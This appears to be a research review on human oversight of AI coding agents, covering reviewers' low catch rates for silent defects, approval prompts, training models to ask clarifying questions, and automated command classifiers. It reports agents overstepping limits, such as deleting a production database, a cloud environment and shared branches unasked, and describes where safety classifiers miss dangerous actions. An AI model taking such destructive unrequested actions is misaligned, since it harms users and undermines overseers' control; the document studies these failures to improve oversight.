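An approval prompt covers a single action, and many users have switched prompts off. These users review only the finished work, if they review anything. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this when nothing on the screen indicates that the work is wrong.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Then 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two. Each task came with a full list of requirements and some automatic checks that the code had to pass before the participant could submit it. The code with silent defects passed these checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks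 covered only basic functions.

One task was to add up the charges on a member's account. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They took some action in most of the cases they missed, and the table shows how far they got.

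| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The biggest drop was between the number of tasks in which participants checked anything and the number in which they checked something relevant. In 23 tasks, they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, they produced the evidence but misread it.

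Participants' confidence did not distinguish good work from bad. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Across the six tasks, the share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, while their average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, at least when compared with each person's usual rating. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed.

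Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The researchers also tracked eye movements with smart glasses but found no reliable sign of good review in them. Across all participants, the eyes moved less during successful reviews, but this pattern disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Pauses in typing were more informative. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, so typing more doesn't necessarily mean a reviewer is paying attention.

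The 39% could be too low or too high for ordinary work. The code mattered to nobody, which one participant gave as a reason to make less effort. But participants also had a written list of requirements to check the code against. Someone who types a vague request has no such list, which should make a wrong guess harder to spot.

### A loop between vague prompts and weak review

The interviews suggest that vague instructions and weak review could feed each other. Interviewees often mentioned short or underspecified prompts as a sign that they weren't paying attention. One said that a prompt written with some thought is long, while a mindless one is more like "Can you do this?" Such a prompt leaves the agent more to guess. If the guess looks plausible, the user has less reason to check the next result, and perhaps less reason to think about the next prompt. The same interviewee checked the system's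 work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

A result can match the wording of a short request and still not be what the user wanted. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gave the example of asking for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes a program that routes the trip through T, but the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop there. The program runs and the route includes T, so a reviewer who looks at it quickly finds nothing wrong.

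Nobody has tested the loop as a whole, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. The claim that inattention shortens prompts rests on what a dozen people remembered about their own behavior. A short prompt can also be an efficient one. "Delete the branch login-test-2," for example, is both short and clear. The claim that vague prompts lead to wrong guesses has much better support, from the experiment by Ji and colleagues.

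The coding experiment offers weak evidence for the last step, from plausible results to less checking. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may not hold up, but it fits the older finding that people stop watching a machine that keeps working.

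Visible failures could break the loop. One interviewee started checking properly again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A silent fallback or a misread request doesn't give users that warning, so the loop would last longest with an agent whose mistakes don't show. The loop would be harmless with an agent that nearly always guessed right, since short prompts and light checking would just save time. To test for the loop, researchers could follow the same users for some weeks, tell a random half about errors they had missed, and see whether that half wrote clearer prompts than the rest.

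### What speed changes

A fast agent leaves little time to step in. The deletion of PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and the script that emptied the developer's live project ran for 103 seconds. Users of five of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) can't easily intervene until the run has finished. Six of the 30 often start work by themselves, for example when an email arrives, and run with nobody involved.

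People seldom watch an agent work, even when they could. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, and most never followed an agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One said that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Not watching was partly sensible, because the developers had split their work into small pieces they could review afterwards.

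Someone who reviews an agent's work afterwards has to deal with its volume. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a silent-defect task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. A person could finish five or six tasks an hour at the slower pace and about ten at the faster one. Some of the extra time went into repairs, so careful checking alone takes less than 10.8 minutes. But a reviewer who has to keep up with an agent delivering ten pieces of work an hour can't spend ten minutes on each.

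Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when an agent fixes one fault, they have to review all the code again, because the fix may have changed something else. People respond to this extra reviewing in different ways. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. One participant recalled doing a lot more fact-checking six months earlier, while another was spending more and more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure. Several agents working together could make this worse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that oversight can reach its limit before people can intervene.

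The reviewer also loses a running picture of the task, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Someone who writes a program learns along the way why each part is there, but a reviewer has to work that out from the result. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size because they hadn't written the code. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to build up situation awareness before a shift, but a user who returns to an agent after lunch usually goes straight to the output.

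Long unattended runs are still rare, but they are getting longer. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses logs from real users, finds that most exchanges with Claude Code are short and only about one turn in 1,000 lasts 55 minutes or more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that in the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

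### Are experienced users less attentive?

In the same Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. But The Decoder concluded from the same data that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

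Interruptions would probably have risen even if attention hadn't changed, because people who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. According to the study, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may just be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

In the *SWE-chat* logs, users sent a correction after roughly 46% of prompts and interrupted in 3.5–5.2% of turns, whereas Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Users caught more misunderstandings than Claude did. But people correct only the mistakes they notice, so we can't tell from their corrections how many mistakes they accepted without noticing.

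### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight needs. People acquire and keep those abilities by doing the work. Because the agent now does it, the reviewer is out of practice when a serious error finally comes.

Much of this is Bainbridge's argument about plant operators, applied to people who are both users and supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues add a training step. If developers treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later models will then produce more of both, making reviews even weaker. This is plausible, since raters may already prefer answers that look complete over useful questions, but it is speculative because nobody has shown it happening in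 a released agent.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they say, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

The coding experiment partly supports both sides. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked about as often as before but recognised defects more often. So people can improve within an hour or two if someone tells them what they missed, although some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. Ordinary work seldom provides that feedback, which may be why the people who frequently delegated work to agents reviewed it no better than those who rarely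 did.

The heavy users didn't review it any worse, either. If overseeing agents quickly made people worse reviewers, the heavy users should have missed more, and with 36 participants a large difference would probably have shown up, though a slow decline could easily have gone undetected. The study of doctors who became worse at finding tumours unaided is better evidence of lasting loss.

### How many wrong guesses get through?

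If an agent makes 10 wrong guesses a week and the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, roughly nine wrong guesses a week will get through.

| | Wrong guesses | Catch rate | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Halve the guesses | 5 | 13.6% | 4.3 |
| Double the catch rate | 10 | 27.2% | 7.3 |

Halving the wrong guesses helps far more here, but only because the reviewer catches so few of them. With g wrong guesses and a catch rate of c, g(1 − c) get through. Halving the guesses reduces that number by g(1 − c)/2, and doubling the catch rate reduces it by gc, so doubling the catch rate helps more when c is above one third. At the coding experiment's catch rate of 39%, halving the guesses leaves 3.0 and doubling the catch rate leaves 2.1. The two changes may also differ greatly in cost.

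Reviewers catch some wrong guesses more easily than others, although the analysis so far assumes they are equally likely to catch any of them. An agent tends to choose a plausible reading of the request, and what makes a wrong reading plausible to the agent may make it plausible to the user too. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the task with the ignored refunds, but only 8% in another task, where the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable.

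Suppose five of the 10 wrong guesses are as easy to catch as the refunds and five are as hard as the timetable. On average, 1.25 of the easy ones and 4.6 of the hard ones get past the reviewer, for a total of 5.85. A new version of the agent then makes half as many mistakes. If it improves equally on both kinds, about 2.9 get through. If it eliminates the easy mistakes and still makes all the hard ones, 4.6 get through, only about a fifth fewer than before. The reviewer's catch rate then drops from 41.5% to 8%, even though the reviewer is just as careful as before.

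Real improvements may well go this way, because mistakes that a person can easily spot are often easy for automatic tests to catch too, both in training and while the agent works. The loop between vague prompts and weak review would add to the problem by concentrating wrong guesses on the days when the reviewer is least attentive. If eight of the 10 guesses came on distracted days with a 5% catch rate, and two on attentive days with a 22% catch rate, about 9.2 would get through, compared with 8.6 in the simple sum.

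Still, weaker review can't cancel out a better agent if the reviewer was catching few wrong guesses to begin with. If a reviewer who caught 13.6% of them stopped looking altogether, five would get through after the halving, compared with 8.6 before it. Halving the wrong guesses always helps when the reviewer was catching fewer than half of them. A user could cancel the gain, though, by giving the better agent twice as much work, or access to more valuable things.

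### Who is responsible after someone clicks "approve"?

When a wrong guess does damage, the record may show that a person approved it, and that person may then be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

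An approval prompt can put a user in the same position. The click looks like a decision, even if the user saw one line of code and had no practical way to tell what it would do. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to a person isn't enough to make that person meaningfully responsible, since people can approve work without understanding it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if a company's approvals are a formality, its agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy says.

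A December 2025 outage at Amazon shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending went down, reportedly for 13 hours. According to Gizmodo, employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but the engineer using it had unusually broad permissions. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

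These accounts are compatible, because the agent could have chosen the deletion while the permissions allowed it. But "user error" leaves open who set those permissions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of its AI tools. A company that presses its engineers to use an agent and lets them skip the second approval is partly responsible for the result.

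The second case was a problem with Amazon's retail site in early 2026. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon wrote that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made a commission error, but whoever left the wiki out of date and whoever let an agent give advice from it without showing how old the wiki was also contributed.

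It may still be reasonable to hold users responsible for what they approve. They are often the only ones who know what their requests meant, and they have less reason to read the work if they can't be blamed for approving it. However, the evidence that blame improves checking is weak, since making professional pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their checking.

It seems fairer to ask whether the person could have caught the mistake with reasonable effort. That depends on whether the prompt showed what would happen, how much time the person had to read it, and how many prompts they had already reviewed. Someone who approves deleting a live database that the prompt clearly names has little excuse. If the prompt shows an unreadable command at the end of a long session, much more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the prompt. Given the results of Anthropic's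 test, a company relying on such prompts can no longer call the failure unforeseeable, though the results don't excuse every careless approver.

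## What makes an assistant ask instead of guess?

When reviewers catch few wrong guesses, the best protection is for the agent to make fewer of them, and the easiest way to achieve that is for users to write clearer requests. Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact resource, because the agents they tested did far worse when the target was vague than when the action was.

### Name the target and the limits

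Naming the target helps an agent more than explaining the purpose. An agent that knows the target can often work out the rest, but it can seldom work out the target from the purpose. For example, "Delete the old branch so that nobody builds on it by mistake" states the action and the purpose, but both apply to every old branch in the repository. A purpose identifies the target only if it fits one candidate better than the others.

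Research on bug reports also suggests that concrete details help more than goals. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed different kinds of information from real bug reports and gave 700 shortened versions to a coding agent. The agent fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% with the full reports. Details of the error, such as the message or where the program crashed, predicted success about three times as strongly as a description of what the program should have done. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

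Stating limits helps too, as Qu and colleagues showed with paired scenarios, but general advice seems to do much less. When Do and colleagues added rules to the prompt, such as inspecting the relevant files first, the average rate of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% in one harness and from 18.2% to 17.0% in another. The studies used different tasks, but the contrast makes sense because a limit such as "touch nothing outside the drafts folder" gives the agent new information, whereas it already knows to look before it edits.

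### Training a model to ask

Users will go on writing vague requests, so researchers have also tried to train models to ask about them. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply according to how the rest of the conversation goes. The model drafts alternative replies to the same message. For each one, a second model plays a user with a hidden goal, and the two continue for a few turns. The whole conversation then gets a score:

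score = task success − length penalty + interactivity.

Task success might be measured by whether the finished code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. Another model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Training favours the replies with the highest average scores, so a question can score higher than an immediate answer if it leads to a better result or a shorter conversation. But a question may also gain points just for being interactive, which could encourage needless questions.

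In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also removes common words, which the user did not request. CollabLLM asks about the user's preferences first, and its final code passes every test.

The researchers compared CollabLLM with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask questions but not trained to. The best version of CollabLLM solved 13.0% of the coding tasks, against 11.0% for the prompted model, and 16.5% of the maths problems, against 12.5%. Its conversations were also shorter. In a study of 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM users took 10.4% less time than users of the ordinary model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one. The questions therefore seem to have saved more time than they took, at least when writing documents.

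Training also made CollabLLM more likely to ask about questions that were already clear. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, and on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. One example is a question about a company's tax losses where the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. Asking about an ambiguous question like this adds 0.3 to the reward. Failing to ask about it, or asking about a clear question, subtracts 0.3. Answering a clear question directly adds nothing beyond the ordinary reward for a right answer.

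The second reward depends on how much the user's reply helps. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the reply. If the reply "2019" raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If the reply doesn't help, the gain is about zero.

The trained model, CIGAsk, asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous financial questions and 26.0% of clear ones. An untrained model prompted to decide whether to ask did worse than chance, asking on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones. CIGAsk's answers had an F1 score of 0.795, compared with 0.581 for the same base model trained only on example conversations, which never asked for clarification.

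These results depend on training data that labels each question as clear or ambiguous, and on a simulated user who always knows what they meant. CIGAsk only answers questions and can't delete anything. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a related approach for agents that use tools.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied a task closer to a coding agent's work. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to question the user before a separate agent starts repairing the program. They rewarded it for asking questions that are specific to the bug, not already answered in the bug report, answerable by the user, and about the most useful kinds of information.

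| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than when it asked no questions. But even with that reward, the full report contained the answer to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, so a user asked three questions could answer about one. The users in this study were also simulated.

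By 2025, commercial chat assistants had begun to ask more clarifying questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gave the newest models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scores of 62–81% for this, while 12 older models scored below 10%. The behavior can be fragile, though. An older Claude model scored 66.9%, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score.

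### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write down how they want their models to handle gaps in instructions. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, warns of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". It also recommends controlling side effects to limit the harm when the assistant understands a task but carries it out badly. For agents, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the model should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

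Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) likewise asks Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. Because waiting for a person can take a lot of time in long tasks, the document suggests making choices reversible where possible. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

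OpenAI and Anthropic both let the model settle small details and want more care when a mistake would do harm. OpenAI emphasizes the assumption behind an action, while Anthropic emphasizes the moment before the damage. An agent that follows either company's document should not empty a folder on a guess. But the documents only state what the developers want, and Baude lost his files about ten months after Anthropic published its constitution.

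### Narrower tools

A harness can make asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. Ji and colleagues recommend such a tool, along with mandatory confirmation for irreversible actions and a check that rejects an empty or vague closing message. They didn't test these measures, and their results give some reason for doubt, since one model asked three times as often in one harness as in another but overstepped just as much.

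CODE-KIT, a system by Do and colleagues, instead changes what the agent can do. They argue that much misbehaviour comes from tools that are too broad, such as a file editor that can still write when the task only requires reading. CODE-KIT has five narrower tools. Two trace which parts of a program depend on which, so that the agent can read the right files first. The other three extract a piece of code, change it in place, or safely remove a function. A separate model reads each request and gives the agent only the tools and written rules that suit the request.

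The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses. The average covers 11 measures, including invalid code, unrequested deletions and failure to do the task.

| What the agent had | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual tools | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules added | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| All five narrow tools added | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1% | 12.3% |

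CODE-KIT cut misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. Much of the gain came from agents better judging how many files to read. The share of smolagents runs in which the agent read too few or too many fell from 52.2% to 20.7%. Agents also failed at fewer tasks. Unrequested deletions fell from 3.3% to 2.5% in smolagents and from 7.0% to 4.4% in OpenHands.

When smolagents had all five narrow tools at once, its task failures rose from 32.1% to 52.6%, and agents sometimes picked the wrong tool. The 52% reduction also depends on the model. With a small Qwen model, the reduction in smolagents was only 12%. In OpenHands, agents could still bypass the narrow tools by using the ordinary editor or typing commands. CODE-KIT can keep an edit within one function, but it can't identify which function a vague request refers to, and it doesn't teach an agent to ask.

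### Do agents ask more when more is at stake?

The closest tests show little sign that agents ask more when a wrong guess would do more damage. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 42.0% of runs when the damage would stay contained and 47.1% when it would reach a shared or live system. They call this flat. The agent may be adjusting slightly, but the increase is small compared with the difference in how much damage a mistake would do.

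*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail. The agent should carry out one task, but should ask or decline on the other because, for example, a fact is missing or the evidence conflicts. About half the pairs involve changing something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest only call for a report.

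Models were no more careful when their actions had direct effects. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that called for a report. Whether a task changes something is a rough measure of stakes, since a wrong report can do more harm than a trivial edit. But some of the failures suggest that the models weren't taking the consequences into account. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after cancelling the flight, when it was too late for a question to help.

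Caution varies between models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that held back correctly more often than it acted correctly (79.0% compared with 76.5%). But a model that is more cautious about everything may not adjust its caution to the stakes.

The training methods above don't teach this either. CIGAsk's penalty for failing to ask is 0.3 whether the mistake would be trivial or disastrous, and CollabLLM's score has no separate term for damage. Ji and colleagues propose training data that links caution to how far an action reaches and how hard it is to undo, but their proposal remains untested.

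### Can an assistant ask too much?

An assistant that asks about everything wastes people's time, and its questions could become one more kind of prompt that people answer without reading. Forcing an assistant to ask can also make its answers worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, an untrained model scored 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when it always had to ask first.

Even a selective assistant can ask mostly needless questions if most requests are clear. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests are ambiguous. At their measured rates, CIGAsk would ask a question on roughly 17 of the ambiguous requests and 21 of the 80 clear ones, and CollabLLM on roughly 11 and 22. More than half of each model's questions would be unnecessary. Users could learn to ignore them, as operators learn to ignore false alarms, so cutting needless questions matters at least as much as adding useful ones.

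The wording of a question probably matters too. "Shall I go ahead?" is effectively an approval prompt, which people can answer by reflex, while "Which of these three branches do you mean?" requires them to look at the branches. None of these studies followed users long enough to show whether good questions also become tiring.

Good questions can also weaken review. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people evaluate an assistant's plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling the installation a week too late. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the plan followed their answers.

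Participants who had answered the assistant's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They were especially likely to accept a plan if the fault was in a part that the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for faults elsewhere). It was partly reasonable for them to accept more plans, because these plans suited their preferences better, and they accepted more of the correct plans too. But the faulty plans broke requirements that were still on the screen.

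At these rates, questions have to reduce the number of faulty results by more than a quarter before fewer of them go unnoticed (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). Good questions might well do that, although CLARITI's reduced failed repairs by less, about 19% (from 77.6% to 63.2%). Software tests, however, can expose many of those failures without relying on a person to notice them.

### "Clean up old branches"

An agent could ask questions without asking about everything, as another case from Anthropic's incident log shows. A user told an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

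The agent was right to start by listing the branches, because reading changes nothing and needs no permission. It should also have checked who had worked on each branch and whether its changes had been merged into the main program. Deleting a merged branch removes little more than a label, but an unmerged one may hold the only copy of somebody's work.

Suppose the agent finds eight old merged branches and three unmerged ones on the user's computer, and 20 more on the server. As before, asking is better than guessing when the burden of a question is less than (1 − p)(1 + L), where p is the chance of a right guess and L is the relative damage from a wrong one. The table uses invented but plausible values and sets the burden at 0.3.

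| Branches | p | L | Ask if the burden is below | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the user for deletion | 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | Proceed |
| Merged, on the user's computer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.22 | Delete reversibly and report |
| Unmerged, on the user's computer | 0.6 | 5 | 2.4 | Ask |
| On the shared server | 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 | Ask |

The agent can record where each of the eight merged branches pointed, delete them, and list them in its closing message with instructions for restoring them. It can use a single question to ask which of the other 23, if any, the user wants to delete, perhaps explaining that three hold unmerged work and 20 are on the shared server. It leaves those 23 alone until the user answers. As the first row shows, naming the target is useful because it lets the agent go ahead even when a mistake would be serious.

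Anthropic's system for vetting commands is stricter. Under its instructions, a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user agrees. The agent would therefore need the user's agreement before deleting the eight merged branches too. Which approach is better depends partly on the user. A programmer can restore a deleted branch in a minute, but for someone who doesn't know how, L might be 1 instead of 0.1. The threshold then rises to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the agent should ask about those branches as well.

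## What keeps human review effective?

A good clarifying question settles what the user meant, but an agent still takes many actions that could go wrong. People who must approve every action stop few of the dangerous ones. The most direct remedy is to ask people for approval less often and let software check the other actions.

### Handing routine approvals to software

In auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, because reading changes nothing and the user can review edits later. A classifier, which is a separate language model, compares most other actions, including shell commands, with the user's request. It blocks actions that look destructive, hard to undo or outside the request. The agent then receives the reason and looks for a safer way. If the classifier keeps blocking it, Claude Code goes back to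 asking the user for approval.

Letting edits through depends on the project having version control, software that keeps earlier versions of every file. Programming projects usually have it, but a folder of lecture notes usually doesn't.

The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs toward blocking, then sends anything flagged to a slower check that reasons before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic reported tests on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real cases of overreach. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the slower check cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

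That is probably a good trade if dangerous actions are rare. If 20 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, the slower check lets through about two more of them but avoids about 810 wrong blocks. Users might well switch off a system that wrongly blocked 810 more actions to catch two more dangerous ones.

The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine of only 52 actions, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A vague instruction can therefore mislead the automated reviewer as well as the agent.

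Software could also predict what each user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues collected choices from 205 people about which personal data an assistant could share. Their system predicted 85.1% of these choices correctly, and its high-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time. But the participants often granted more access than they should have, and a system that learns from such choices may do the same.

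### Does auto mode do better than people?

In August 2026 Anthropic compared auto mode with the 1,053 testers who had each seen one dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of those commands (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode's performance did not decline in long sessions.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. They stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but approved 800 of them. People seem to have particular trouble with the commands that the classifier misses. Adding these testers' review to auto mode would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

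Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Another model graded the harm in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the job. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common per session with auto mode (3 × 2.4 = 7.2, compared with 6.3). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets people run its agents for longer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every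 plan.

An outside test of auto mode found worse results. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an agent and a classifier model from other companies, so they tested the design rather than Anthropic's models. Of 682 tasks in which carrying out a request naively does harm, 14.8% ended in harm. The researchers then replaced the classifier's procedure with their own, CAPER, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and judges what changed. With the same agent and judging model, the share ending in harm fell to 10.0%. On 102 tasks where the wording of the command gave no sign of danger, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, though the researchers built this second set themselves and it favors CAPER.

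Evidence about effects also helped the judging model avoid blocking harmless commands. Each of the 102 tasks had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless result. The model blocked the command in 61.8% of the twins without the report of what had changed, and in 1.0% with it.

Anyone comparing automated reviewers needs to know how often each one allows forbidden actions and how often it blocks permitted ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a guardrail that blocked every forbidden action but also rejected some permitted ones each time the researchers trained it. It proposes testing any change to a guardrail on a fixed set of legitimate requests, so that developers can't count a stricter system as an improvement if it has stopped approving them.

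### Approving plans, and choosing when to check

Some decisions still need a person, and how the harness presents them affects how well people decide. People reject plans far more often than single commands, so it seems sensible to ask them to approve the plan and let the agent carry out the steps.

Plan approval is limited because people still accept many faulty plans, as they did with the assistant that asked about smart locks, and because the agent may depart from a plan after the user approves it. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. An approved plan therefore works best as a limit the harness can enforce, for instance by requiring new approval before any deletion the plan didn't mention.

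Users can also check the work at intervals while it is under way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when these checks save time. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets k steps in a row right with probability p to the power k. In their eight-step shopping task, p was 0.875, so the agent got the whole task right only about 34% of the time, but got the first four steps right about 59% of the time. A check after step four can stop the agent from building four more steps on a mistake.

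Their model estimates the time from the last verified step to the end of the task for each possible next check:

expected time = checking + P(all right) × remaining time + P(error) × (finding + fixing + redoing + remaining time).

It works backwards from the end of the task, picking the check that makes this time shortest. Checks are more frequent when the agent is error-prone and less frequent when checking is slow.

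Forty-eight people tried both this schedule and checking only at the end, using a simulated agent. The schedule cut the average time from about 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of them preferred it. Time fell by about 29% when the error came early, barely fell when it came in the middle, and rose by 4.5% when it came late.

The model counts only time, so a wrong step that takes 20 seconds to redo has the same weight whether it put the wrong item in a shopping cart or emailed a confidential file to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. They also assume that a user who checks will see the error. If people miss many errors, a check that finds nothing wrong is weaker evidence than the model implies, and extra checks might make people even less attentive.

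### Showing the consequences

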